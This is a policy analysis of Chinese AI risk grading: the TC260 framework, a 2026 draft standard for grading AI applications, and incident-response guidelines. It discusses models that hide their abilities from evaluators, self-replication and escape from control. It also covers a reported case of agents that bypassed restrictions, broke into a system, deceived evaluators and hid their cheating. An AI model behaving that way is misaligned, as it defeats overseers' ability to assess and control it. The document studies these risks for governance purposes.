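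None of these dangers is among the three factors that TC260 names for grading. On a charitable reading they still count, because the principle on agile governance calls for analysing inherent, application and derivative risks, then grading risk by the three factors, then choosing measures to match. A regulator could therefore start from the entry on deceptive models and grade that risk like any other. But the deception would have to affect the grade through "level of intelligence", since it has little to do with the scenario or the number of users.

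The passage on catastrophic norms is even weaker. It commits to no more than studying them "actively", and the same sentence names promoting innovation as the "first priority". Unlike those in version 1.0, the principles now include human survival and development among the interests that call for timely action, but they don't specify which finding about a model would show that those interests were at risk.

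### How the grading works

The grading scale has five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Three factors determine the level:

- Application scenario is the setting and purpose of the system. A model that helps run a power grid would presumably rank above the same model writing advertisements.
- Level of intelligence (智能化水平) is the only factor that could reflect the abilities of the underlying model.
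- Scale of application is how widely people use the system.

Version 3.0 keeps all three factors and has a three-page appendix on grading principles. Its main text lists the factors with the word 等 ("and so on"), so the list is open. A regulator could therefore add dangerous capability as a fourth factor without contradicting the framework.

Unlike the grades for computer networks, which start from the harm a failure would do, this scale starts from the system and its use, so the grader has to infer the harm. That could suit frontier models better, but it also leaves much more to the grader's judgement.

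A grade is supposed to determine how strict the safety measures are. TC260 writes that grading should lead to matching countermeasures, and 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's state radio, presents closer matching as one of the changes in version 3.0. But neither this report nor SESEC's summary gives a specific duty for any level, including "extremely serious risk".

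Version 2.0 left that work to sector regulators, who were asked to adopt the grading system and adapt it to their own fields, according to Sheehan and Singer. This makes sense for a diagnostic tool or a trading system, since a health or financial regulator knows which errors are serious. It works badly for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector. The health regulator might grade a hospital's chatbot and the financial regulator a bank's, both built on the same model, and neither would have much reason to ask whether that model could help someone culture a pathogen. Delegating the grades to sectors therefore pushes the system towards grading applications, whether or not that was the intention.

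### Whether "level of intelligence" works as a capability trigger

Regulators could use the intelligence factor as a trigger only if they had a definition of it, could measure it, and let it raise a grade independently of the other two factors.

The factor's meaning is uncertain because version 3.0's main text names it in its principles without defining it, and neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a definition. The Chinese term, 智能化, doesn't settle the matter, because people also use it for factories, cars and household appliances, where it means roughly how "smart" or automated something is. A high level could mean that a system acts without much human direction, that it performs well on difficult problems, or both. A system can have one of these traits without the other, as with a warehouse robot that may run without supervision but be incapable of anything else, or a highly capable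 chatbot that may do nothing until someone types a question.

Even a clear measure of general intelligence would be only a rough guide to the dangers at issue. A specialised biological design tool that can't hold a conversation could provide serious weapons uplift. A general model with excellent scores might know little about pathogens because its developer filtered the training data, as TC260 recommends. General and dangerous abilities tend to rise together, so a high general level could be a useful reason to test a model further, much as the EU uses training compute. The framework would then need a second step in which someone tests the model for weapons, hacking or replication capabilities.

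Officials have described testing arrangements that could support such a step. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state media that evaluation should combine companies' self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Li wants these tests to be dynamic and "scenario-based" (场景化), which suggests examining systems in particular uses. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, listed professional tests that China does not yet run routinely, including checks for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are worth running, but none would show what a model could do if a skilled user removed its guardrails, and a capability trigger would have to be based on that result.

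Version 3.0 itself contains a further difficulty for any measured level of intelligence. If a model recognises an evaluation and hides its abilities, it may receive a lower level than its abilities warrant, and perhaps a lower grade. This error would be most likely for the models that most need a high grade, because hiding an ability requires recognising the test and planning around it. Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise, or train the model further on the task to see whether its performance improves. A presumption based on training compute avoids the problem, since the model cannot influence the figure.

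The hardest requirement is that intelligence alone should be able to raise the grade. Whether it can depends on how the grading combines intelligence with the other two factors, scenario and scale. SESEC writes only that the grading evaluates risk "based on" the three factors, and Sheehan and Singer write only that it "takes into account" all three. Almost any rule would fit these descriptions, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose an assessor scores each factor from 1 to 5. A frontier model that a few researchers use in a laboratory might get 1 for scenario, 5 for intelligence and 1 for scale. An ordinary chatbot that answers patients' questions in hospitals across the country might get 4, 2 and 4.

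| Hypothetical rule | Frontier model in a laboratory (1, 5, 1) | Hospital chatbot (4, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score decides | 5 | 4 |
| Average of the three | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| The lowest score decides | 1 | 2 |
| Scores multiplied, out of 125 | 5 | 32 |

Only the first rule makes intelligence a capability trigger. Under the other three, the chatbot outranks the frontier model. Giving intelligence more weight in the average would raise the frontier model's score, which is 5 on intelligence and 1 on each of the other two factors. If intelligence has weight *w* and the other factors share the rest, the model scores 5*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 4*w*. Intelligence would therefore need three-quarters of the total weight for the model to reach 4, the equivalent of "major risk". Regulators are unlikely to choose that weighting for a scale also used in hospitals, banks and factories.

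There is a reasonable case for combining the factors in a way that keeps the laboratory model's grade low, but a grade that rises only with scale would come too late for the developer to withhold the model. A model with few users has had little opportunity to do harm, and strict duties on every capable research system would slow work that TC260 wants to encourage. However, if the laboratory publishes the model's parameters, its scale of application may go from a dozen people to many thousands within days, and the laboratory can't recall the copies if the grade later rises. TC260 recognises part of this problem in version 3.0, noting that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers can't repair every copy.

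Two of the three factors, scenario and scale, can also be known only once the model is in use. Before release, an assessor would have to guess them or leave them out. The factors therefore fit the research and development stage poorly, although the framework does include separate safety guidelines for that stage.

On the available evidence, "level of intelligence" seems to be a place where a capability trigger could be added, rather than an existing one. The CAC's own announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, described the framework only as "exploring" methods of risk grading. Ten days after that release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading, and that work has since produced a draft method for grading AI applications.

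### The appendix on agents

Version 3.0 has a separate risk management framework for agents in Appendix 2. This is the longest of the three appendices, with nine pages in Chinese compared with three for the grading principles. The emphasis reflects large models' move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the AI law institute of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), dates to late 2025. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of an interview with China Central Television, Wen adds that what agents do in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

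The main text of version 3.0 divides the risks of agents into four kinds:

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals or imitates an agent's credentials, or the operator gives it too much access |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands its instructions, drifts from the task or has its goal hijacked |
| Use of tools | An attacker tampers with a tool or with the data it returns |
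| Memory | The agent stores something it shouldn't, remembers it wrongly, or leaks it to a thief |

Most of these are familiar security problems, in which an outsider attacks the agent or its operator sets it up badly. They would affect a weak agent as much as a highly capable one, and perhaps more, since a weak agent is easier to fool. The risk that an agent will attack someone else's network on its own initiative appears separately, under threats to cybersecurity. Version 3.0 also has a section on robots and other physical systems, where "loss of control" again seems to mean a malfunction, in this case one that can spread from a single machine through a group.

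The appendix on agents is separate from the appendix on grading, and neither Xinhua's announcement nor the state media coverage mentions levels specific to agents. A regulator might grade agents by their permissions, with stricter rules for an agent that can spend money or run code than for one that only reads a calendar. This would be practical because an inspector can check an agent's permissions without measuring its intelligence. But it would miss the cases in TC260's box, in which models obtained access that nobody had given them. To catch those, the regulator would have to grade agents by what they could do with their starting permissions, which requires a capability test.

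### A yardstick for regulators

No version of the framework is binding, so a company breaks no law by ignoring its grading principles. When asked in the interview how a document without mandatory force could change what companies do, Wen said that a company that adopts the recommendations may win more trust from its users, and that regulators can use the framework as a 标尺, a measuring stick or yardstick, when they supervise companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the interview, translates the word as "benchmark" and says regulators "may" follow the guideline.

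If Wen is right, the framework could affect developers without becoming law. A CAC official reviewing a filing might ask how the developer deals with models that conceal their abilities, and cite the entry on this in version 3.0. Developers who depend on the regulator's goodwill would probably not object that the framework is voluntary. Earlier versions have also contributed to firmer rules. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 drew up a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by the autumn of 2025.

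Labelling was a good candidate for a standard because an inspector can see whether a label is there. But the framework offers no similarly checkable criterion for weapons uplift or self-replication, so an official who wanted to hold back a model on those grounds would have to decide what counts as too capable and defend that decision to a company with far more technical staff.

Wen's view of how strict safety measures should be resembles the logic of a capability trigger. Later in the interview, carried by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen rejects a fixed balance between safety and innovation and says that safety measures should become stricter if innovation reveals a high risk and can relax if the risk is lower. Taken at face value, this would allow a developer's obligations to be tightened after a worrying laboratory test, before the developer had any customers. But Wen doesn't propose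 a test or a threshold, and the example under discussion, raised by the interviewer, was version 3.0's red lines for downloading and using open-source models. These prohibit certain acts by users, and they can be the same for a weak model and a very strong one.

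## The 2026 draft standard for grading AI applications

On July 15, 2026, TC260's secretariat published a draft national standard that turns the framework's grading principles into a method. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gives the Chinese title as 网络安全技术 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法, roughly "Cybersecurity technology: classification and grading methods for the security of AI applications". The word 应用 (application) in the title limits the standard's scope. According to China Briefing, developers and operators of AI applications would use the method themselves, so companies would normally grade their own products.

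As AI applications multiply, a common scale would help regulators concentrate on those most likely to do harm. By the end of 2025 companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC, and algorithm filings of all kinds have passed 6,000. The State Council's "AI+" initiative is also spreading AI through the rest of the economy.

### The method in order

As China Briefing describes it, the method has four parts:

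1. **Classification.** The company identifies types of risk from three aspects of the application: its scenario (such as finance, healthcare or education), its task (content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and its intelligence capabilities, meaning how capable and autonomous the system is.
2. **Grading.** The company assesses how likely each risk is to occur and how severe the impact would be. The levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major.
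3. **The strictest grade prevails.** Where different levels could apply, the application as a whole takes the highest.
4. **Reassessment.** The company repeats the exercise over the life of the application.

The draft's reference to capability and autonomy partly clarifies the framework's "level of intelligence", which could have meant either. In the framework, intelligence is one of three factors that determine the grade, whereas in the draft it helps the company identify an application's risks, whose likelihood and severity then set the grade. A very capable system would therefore get a high grade only if someone connected its capability to a specific risk and judged that risk to be serious.

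In January 2026, TC260 issued a draft practice guide for comment, a general manual for organisations that build or use AI applications. It falls between the two and refers readers to a national standard on grading, presumably the one that followed in July.

| Document | What the grader considers |
|---|---|
| Framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale |
| Practice guide, January 2026 | The risks identified, scenario, level of intelligence, "and so on" |
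| Draft standard, July 2026 | Scenario, task and intelligence to identify risks; likelihood and severity to grade them |

Scale is no longer one of the named aspects, although the number of users presumably still affects likelihood and severity.

The strictest-grade rule is the most promising part of the draft for anyone worried about catastrophe. If a company finds low risks in four areas and a major risk in a fifth, the application counts as major-risk, whereas averaging would dilute the bad result. However, China Briefing's phrase "overall level" suggests that the rule applies after each area has been graded. Each grade already combines severity with likelihood, so a low likelihood may have pulled down the grade for weapons uplift despite the severity of a weapons disaster. If TC260 meant the rule to apply earlier, so that extreme severity or extreme capability is enough by itself, the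 draft would contain something close to a capability trigger.

### The appendix of risks

An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. China Briefing does not name the individual risks or give their severities. It compares the taxonomy to version 2.0 of the framework, which it says added frontier concerns such as loss of control. The appendix therefore probably includes loss of control, but China Briefing does not confirm this.

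TC260's earlier documents suggest where the entries would go. It put loss of control under ethics in version 1.0 of the framework and later under derivative risks, and the draft has a place for both. TC260 has treated self-replication as one element of loss of control, so a separate entry seems unlikely. Weapons uplift would fit best under the physical world, where people would be harmed.

The wording of an entry matters, as a companion guide on ethics shows. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* lists "weakening of human control" among the five main risk categories in TC260's draft of that guide. The phrase could cover both a system that evades its operators and a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends. TC260 released the guide in May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026)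 reports that its official description is a "principle-based and reference technical document", which puts it near the bottom of the legal hierarchy.

The severity assigned to a risk in the appendix may matter more than whether the risk is listed. If the appendix lists weapons uplift without setting its severity, the developer of a dangerous model decides both the severity and the likelihood. A company could dispute only the likelihood if the appendix fixed the severity at the top of the scale.

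The appendix also predates version 3.0 of the framework, which came out two months after the draft and contains the framework's most explicit language on frontier AI. That version has entries on models that deceive evaluators and agents that launch cyberattacks unprompted. TC260 could add both when it revises the standard, and the second would fit naturally in the domain of cyber systems.

### Two systems under the method

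The two systems below are hypothetical, as are the judgements about their risks.

A hospital group runs a chatbot that uses patients' descriptions of their symptoms to advise them to call an ambulance, book an appointment or rest at home. The underlying model is small and unremarkable, but millions of people use the service. Meanwhile, a developer publishes the parameters of a new general-purpose model that gives a competent amateur real help in making a biological weapon. Nobody has built a product on it yet.

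The method is easy to apply to the chatbot. Its scenario is healthcare, its task is decision support and its intelligence is modest. It might miss a heart attack, leak medical records or give worse advice to people who describe their symptoms in dialect. With millions of users, it will almost certainly miss an emergency at some point. The harm would be grave for the patient but limited for society, so "relatively serious" seems a plausible grade, and "major" is possible if the service handles many urgent cases.

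The hospital group can also take steps to lower the grade. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that TC260's draft guide for healthcare keeps physicians as the decision-makers. If a doctor or nurse reviewed every recommendation to stay at home, fewer errors would reach patients, and the likelihood would fall. Application-based grading therefore gives operators of systems like this a reason to take the right precautions.

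The weapons-capable model cannot be classified, because it has no scenario and no task. The practice guide adopts an international definition of an AI application as a use of AI that operates in a stakeholder's setting to achieve an intended result. It defines a foundation model separately, as something that can form part of many applications. If the July draft uses the same definitions, which seems likely given how closely the two documents fit together, a model without an application falls outside the method and receives no grade. That may be worse than a low grade, which would at least mean that someone had assessed the model.

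The standard could still cover the model indirectly if its developer ran a public chatbot on it, since the chatbot would need a grade. But an assessor could reasonably give the chatbot credit for its filters, its logs and the developer's power to ban users, none of which apply to downloaded copies of the model.

Or another company might use the model to build a homework helper, and the method doesn't make clear how to grade it. If the grade reflects everything the underlying model can do, the strictest-grade rule should put the homework helper, and every other product built on the model, at a very high level. That would be a kind of capability trigger, but it would fall on companies that didn't create the danger and probably can't test for it. If the grade reflects only what the homework helper is for, it again leaves out the model's ability to help with weapons. In either case, nobody grades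 the copy on a terrorist's own computer.

Regulators could try to close the gap by treating publication as a use of the model. The scenario would then be "anyone, for any purpose", which stretches the definition but describes an open-weight release fairly well. The developer would still have to assess likelihood and severity, and a five-level scale can handle rare catastrophes badly.

### Likelihood and severity

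China Briefing describes a "comprehensive assessment" of the two and doesn't mention a formula. Risk managers often score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, and companies might do the same here.

All the figures in this example are invented for illustration. Each step on either scale represents a tenfold change. A likelihood of 5 means the harm is almost certain within a year, 4 means one chance in ten, and so on down to 1, for one in 10,000 or less. A severity of 1 means about one death, 2 means about ten, and so on up to 5, for 10,000 or more. Products of the two scores from 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 9 general, 10 to 14 relatively serious, 15 to 19 major, and 20 or above extraordinarily major. In the example, the chatbot's errors cause ten deaths a year in total, and an attack using the model would kill a million people.

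| System | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year | Likelihood × severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage chatbot | Almost certain | 10 | 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Relatively serious |
| Weapons-capable model | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Relatively serious |
| The same model, less likely attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 × 5 = 5 | General |

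The chatbot and the model get the same grade in the first two rows, although the model causes a hundred times as many deaths on average. In the last row, the model is ten times as deadly as the chatbot but ranks one level lower.

Multiplying the real quantities would correctly put the model far above the chatbot, because one chance in 1,000 of a million deaths works out at 1,000 deaths a year. The scores distort this comparison in two ways. First, the severity scale stops at 10,000 deaths, so an attack that kills a million people gets the same score as one that kills 10,000. Without that ceiling, a million deaths would score 7. Second, each step represents a tenfold change, so adding the scores would track average deaths better than multiplying them. With both changes, the model would score 2 + 7 = 9 and the chatbot 5 + 2 = 7, and the difference of two steps would match the hundredfold difference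 in deaths.

A recent industry standard includes harm to a single organisation in its top risk level. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai, describes the standard, YD/T 7173-2026, which took effect on November 1, 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. It grades AI risks in four levels by their impact. The lowest level covers small property losses or damage to an organisation's reputation. The highest, "severe", covers events such as a shutdown of an organisation's key business or a leak of its key data. A company that used only those examples would put a pandemic and a long outage at one bank in the same level.

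Likelihood is also much harder to estimate for the model than for the chatbot. The hospital group can check how often patients the chatbot sent home later arrived in an ambulance. Nobody has comparable records of biological attacks with AI help, so the choice between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 is largely a guess. In the example, choosing the smaller figure lowers the grade by one level, and the company making the guess would prefer the lower grade.

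China's older grading systems for networks and data avoid this difficulty because they leave out likelihood. A national television channel can't lower the level of its broadcasting system by showing that breakdowns are rare. If TC260 had applied this approach to AI, a serious weapons risk would put a system at the top of the scale, however unlikely the harm.

It makes sense for TC260 to include likelihood, because almost any general-purpose system could conceivably contribute to some disaster, and a scale that considered only the worst case might put most of them at the top. One compromise would be to grade any risk of the highest severity as at least "major", however unlikely it seemed. Likelihood would still count for ordinary risks, and the change would fit the strictest-grade rule well. It still wouldn't help with models that the method never grades.

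### What a grade would require

The July draft explains how to grade AI applications, and the January practice guide shows what TC260 might want companies to do with the grades. The list of drafters suggests what kind of systems TC260 had in mind. It includes two large state banks, data centres under the health, education and emergency ministries, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi.

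The guide's main idea is that every party that builds, deploys or runs an application must have a "safety capability maturity" level at least as high as the application's grade. The company assesses each party after grading the application. If a party falls short, it must improve or the company must replace it. A hospital group with a level 3 chatbot would therefore need a developer at level 3 or above and would have to reach level 3 itself.

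This is a more concrete consequence than anything reported for the framework's five levels. The guide counts model developers among the parties that build an application, so a careless developer might lose customers in sensitive industries. But maturity measures how well an organisation manages safety, so the rule would not stop a very mature company from creating a model that is too dangerous to publish.

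Other parts of the guide would suit loss of control better if they applied to models without products. During planning, companies should prepare for one-click human takeover, rollback to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. These measures apply to AI applications generally, not only those with high grades. When a company retires a system, it should dispose of the model's parameters so that nobody can recover or load them, which is impossible for an open-weight model once other people have copies.

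The guide's tests resemble those in the filing regime, with additions for machines and important decisions:

- For generated content, testers check whether safeguards prevent illegal, harmful, misleading or inaccurate output.
- For systems that control physical devices, they check for unplanned collisions, violent shaking and frequent stalling.
- For major decisions, they check whether people can understand the result, whether it holds up when someone interferes with the input, and whether the system contains a backdoor.

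Like the filing tests, the content tests check whether safeguards work, not how much the model knows.

This limits what reassessment can achieve. Under the guide, a company repeats the tests every year. It also runs them after a major incident or a significant change in the application's scenario, level of intelligence or scale, to see whether its safety design still works. It then returns to the planning stage, where grading takes place, only if the design fails. So a significant rise in intelligence prompts a check, as an important model update does under the filing standard. But suppose an upgrade gives the model behind the triage chatbot an expert's knowledge of virology. The chatbot would probably still refuse the testers' questions and give sound advice about chest pain. It would then pass, and the company would have no reason under the guide to grade it again.

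The guide also tells companies to identify risks using version 2.0 of the framework, so a conscientious company would at least read about weapons knowledge and loss of control before choosing a grade. Because the guide specifies that version, the new entries in version 3.0 won't be part of the process unless TC260 updates the reference.

### Legal force and the comment deadline

The July draft is not currently binding. If TC260 finalises it, China Briefing expects it to become a recommended standard (GB/T), so it would matter mainly where a regulator used it to judge compliance with a binding duty. A company running the triage chatbot has such duties under China's personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for mishandling patients' records. A regulator might ask why the company gave such a service a low grade.

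This route is mostly unavailable for weapons uplift or self-replication, because no binding rule yet requires developers to test for or limit these capabilities. Regulators would therefore have no specific developer obligation to assess using the standard. State-owned buyers that require a grade in their tenders would ask about applications, because that is what they buy.

Regulators could later attach new duties to the grades. China Briefing suggests these could include stricter filing, assessment or licensing for applications at the higher levels. It advises companies to design their products, the scope of deployment and human oversight around a target grade now, since changing a live product will cost more. The advice is commercially reasonable and may lead to better safeguards for the chatbot, but companies will also learn which descriptions of a product produce a low grade.

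The deadline for comments on the draft is uncertain. China Briefing gives it as September 13, 2027, and remarks that a 14-month consultation is unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, gives the same date. The year should probably be 2026, since September 13, 2026 is exactly sixty days after the draft's release. TC260 also tends to move quickly. It allowed about two weeks for comments on its healthcare guide in June, and USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026) reports a two-week period for guides on AI browsers and agents in July. Those were practice guides, which rank lower than national standards and may need less time, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Only TC260's own notice could settle the date.

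If the correct year is 2026, the consultation has closed and TC260 may already be revising the text. If it is 2027, the five levels could remain provisional for well over a year. Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft as open for comment in August 2026, which fits either date. Neither source mentions a revised version.

A mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications may bind companies before the grading standard does. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed it at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on July 18, three days after the grading draft came out, according to Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). The group also voted on moving six guidance documents towards public comment, for broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services.

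Companies would have to comply with the agent standard. If TC260 wrote stricter requirements into it for agents with higher grades, the July method would become binding for those agents even if its own status didn't change. But Sina's account doesn't mention grades. The title of the planned standard, 智能体应用安全基本要求, also contains the word for "application" again, so the standard would cover an agent that a company has deployed, but perhaps not the model it runs on.

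## Grades for AI incidents in the emergency response guidelines

In September 2025, TC260 issued a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services that ranks security incidents on four levels. Unlike the five draft grades for applications, these levels are final, and providers can use them now.

The draft already had the same criteria and number of levels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. TC260 took comments on it for two weeks in December 2024 and adopted the final text on September 15, 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* records. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out the same day and has long passages on weapons knowledge and rogue AI. The guide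 contains almost none of that material and mostly covers ways a public chatbot can fail.

### Types of incident and levels of severity

AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- In a content security incident, the service produces harmful or illegal information, as existing national AI standards define it. The examples include sharing techniques for cyberattacks, hacking or data theft.
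- Data security incidents include leaks, tampering, and "poisoning", in which someone plants bad data to corrupt a model.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and flooding the service with traffic until it fails.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories instead of three, but the two accounts are compatible. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) names the same three types "among others" and explains that TC260 took its classification from GB/T 20986-2023, an existing national standard.

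An incident's severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses, and the harm to society. Its reach and the sensitivity of the data affect the level through these criteria, as the examples for the top two levels show. Duration isn't a separate criterion, though a long outage would presumably increase the losses.

| Level | Name | Example | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
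| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | Immediate |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data | Immediate |
| 3 | Significant | – | Immediate |
| 4 | General | – | Routine |

Level 1 is the most severe, the reverse of the numbering for computer networks. The scale follows the general *Emergency Response Law* (revised 2024), whose Article 3 sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four levels by social harm, reach and other factors.

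How the three criteria combine is unclear, but the Level 1 example suggests that harm to society alone can be enough. A flood of false stories might threaten national security without costing the provider money or damaging its systems. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) gives a similar example from the draft, in which manipulated models or harmful content that disrupts public safety could count as Grade 1.

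### What a provider does

The guide divides the work into four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The provider writes response plans, sets up an incident response team, and trains and drills its staff. It also maintains keyword lists and a knowledge base of security risks, and strengthens its defences against attack.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Automated tools watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, along with system traffic, and alert staff to anything abnormal.
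3. **Response.** The team assesses the incident, assigns a level and activates the matching plan. It may suspend the service or retrain the model. It then investigates, restores the service and tests it.
4. **Review.** The provider audits what happened and updates its plans, manuals and training.

The level matters mainly in two of these phases. During preparation, the provider plans different measures for each type and level of incident. During the response, it reports Levels 1 to 3 to the authorities immediately and Level 4 through routine channels. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 may therefore matter more in practice than the one between Levels 1 and 2, because if a provider underrates a Level 3 incident, the regulator finds out later. The document is a practice guide, so a provider can't be penalised under it for grading an incident wrongly.

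### An incident grade and a model tier

An incident grade ranks an event by the damage it does, whereas a model tier triggered by capability can apply before the model is released. Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of precaution to fire escapes, which limit losses once a fire has started, and fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires.

Grading incidents works reasonably well for most chatbot failures. Werner describes a case study in the draft guide in which an AI system gave out misleading medical information, and the provider stopped the spread and corrected the error. Some people may have been hurt, but the provider learned from the error and could prevent a repeat. In a pandemic, such lessons may come too late to be useful.

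Grading incidents by harm may also delay the response. Suppose an AI system escapes and the number of copies doubles every day. After ten days there are about 1,000 copies, and after twenty about a million. The copies might do no visible harm in the first week, when they would be easiest to shut down, so the incident would get a low level or go unnoticed. By the time the harm justified Level 1, responders might have lost their best chance to stop the copies. A model tier based on the ability to self-replicate would have applied before the system made its first copy.

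The two approaches can work together. The EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers for capability tiers, also sets incident reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even if no one has been harmed yet.

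### Whether an escape or a weapons attack would reach Level 1

A cyberattack by an AI system is the easiest case to fit into the guide. Zhang and colleagues list AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents it covers. If an agent shut down a regional power grid, the importance of the affected service and the harm to society would both support a grade of Level 1. But the grade would be the same if a human hacker had done it with ordinary software. The system's autonomy doesn't affect the grade, though it may be the best reason to expect another attack.

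An escape without an attack is harder to grade. If a model copied itself onto rented servers and then did nothing noticeable, it would disrupt no service, cost its developer little and cause no measurable social harm. That looks like Level 4 at most on the three criteria. The escape could reach Level 1 only if its consequences were severe enough, or if an assessor counted the prospect of future harm as social harm.

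A real case shows the difficulty. In September 2026, China Central Television reported on a United Nations scientific panel's brief about an incident that July. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise got around their restrictions and broke into another company's system. They deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instructions. The brief's title refers to the risk of losing human control.

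If a Chinese developer's agents did the same, the break-in would probably count as a cyberattack. But the developer could argue that the guide covers generative AI services and that an internal exercise isn't one. Even if the guide applied, the grade would depend on what the agents damaged. If the victim lost little and the public noticed nothing, the incident might reach only Level 3 or 4. None of the criteria cover the deception, which is probably the most worrying part.

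Weapons misuse has two stages, and the guide treats them very differently. In the first, a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for growing a pathogen. This would have to count as a content security incident, but that category relies on existing national standards, and the main standard's list of 31 risks does not include weapons. The guide's own examples include hacking techniques, but AI Safety in China found no reference to other dangerous forms of misuse. The conversation would also cause no immediate harm or loss, and the provider might never notice it because the service would be working normally.

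In the second stage, someone carries out the attack. The harm to society would now easily justify Level 1, but the authorities would learn nothing new from the grade. Suspending the chatbot might stop a second attacker from getting the same help. If the attacker had used a downloaded open-weight model, there might be no service to suspend and no provider to file a report.

So both dangers can reach the top level, most plausibly through harm to society, but only after something terrible has happened. A capability alone can't reach that level because the guidelines grade events.

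### A base for frontier risks

Concordia AI also notes in its newsletter that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks or mention loss of control. But it argues that the guide creates basic systems and communication channels that could later support responses to catastrophic risks. Trivium China is blunter in its title, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), but acknowledges in the article that the guide covers a range of risks, including cyberattacks.

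Concordia's optimism seems reasonable for some parts of the guide. A provider that already monitors conversations in real time could add warning signs of weapons research to its filters. A team that has practised suspending a service after a data leak would probably do it faster in a worse emergency. Established channels to the regulator would help in almost any crisis, and companies can't easily build them during one.

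Other parts would need more than an extra entry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in a loss of control emergency, companies that rent out computing power should look for signs of rogue replication and cut off the hardware. A developer following the guide would be watching its own service, while the escaped copies might be running on someone else's machines. Zhang and colleagues would also add capability thresholds to the preparation phase and regular tests for dangerous capabilities to the monitoring phase, which would turn the guide's first two phases into something like a system of model tiers. The four incident levels would be little help in designing that system because they don't describe what a model can do.

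### The national emergency plan

In February 2025, seven months before the guide, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Emergency Response Plan, which has far more authority than the guide. AI safety appears once in the plan, in a list of things that local governments and departments should monitor for early signs of an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list is weak evidence, because it also includes crop pests, traffic conditions and unusual movements in financial markets. Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for AI risk warning and emergency response systems is better evidence that the leadership is concerned, but it doesn't show how large a disaster they have in mind.

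AI is absent from the plan's list of emergency types, so officials would have to classify an AI disaster by its effects:

| Event | Likely type under the plan | Coordinating body |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system attacks computer networks | Accident (cybersecurity) | The CAC, under its Party name |
| An AI-assisted pathogen causes an epidemic | Public health emergency | National Health Commission |
| Terrorists use a weapon that AI helped them make | Social security event | Ministry of Public Security |

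The first two types use the same four levels as the Emergency Response Law, and the State Council or a department it names sets the criteria. Social security events, which include terrorism, have separate grading rules. A weapons attack might therefore fall outside the four general levels.

The plan has two more four-level scales, one for warnings and one for the government's response. Neither has criteria specific to AI. A department could supply some, as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has done for data security incidents in its sector. The ministry grades these by how widely and how badly they affect national security, companies' networks, production and the economy. The CAC would be the obvious body to write similar criteria for AI, but it would still be grading incidents rather than the capabilities of AI systems.

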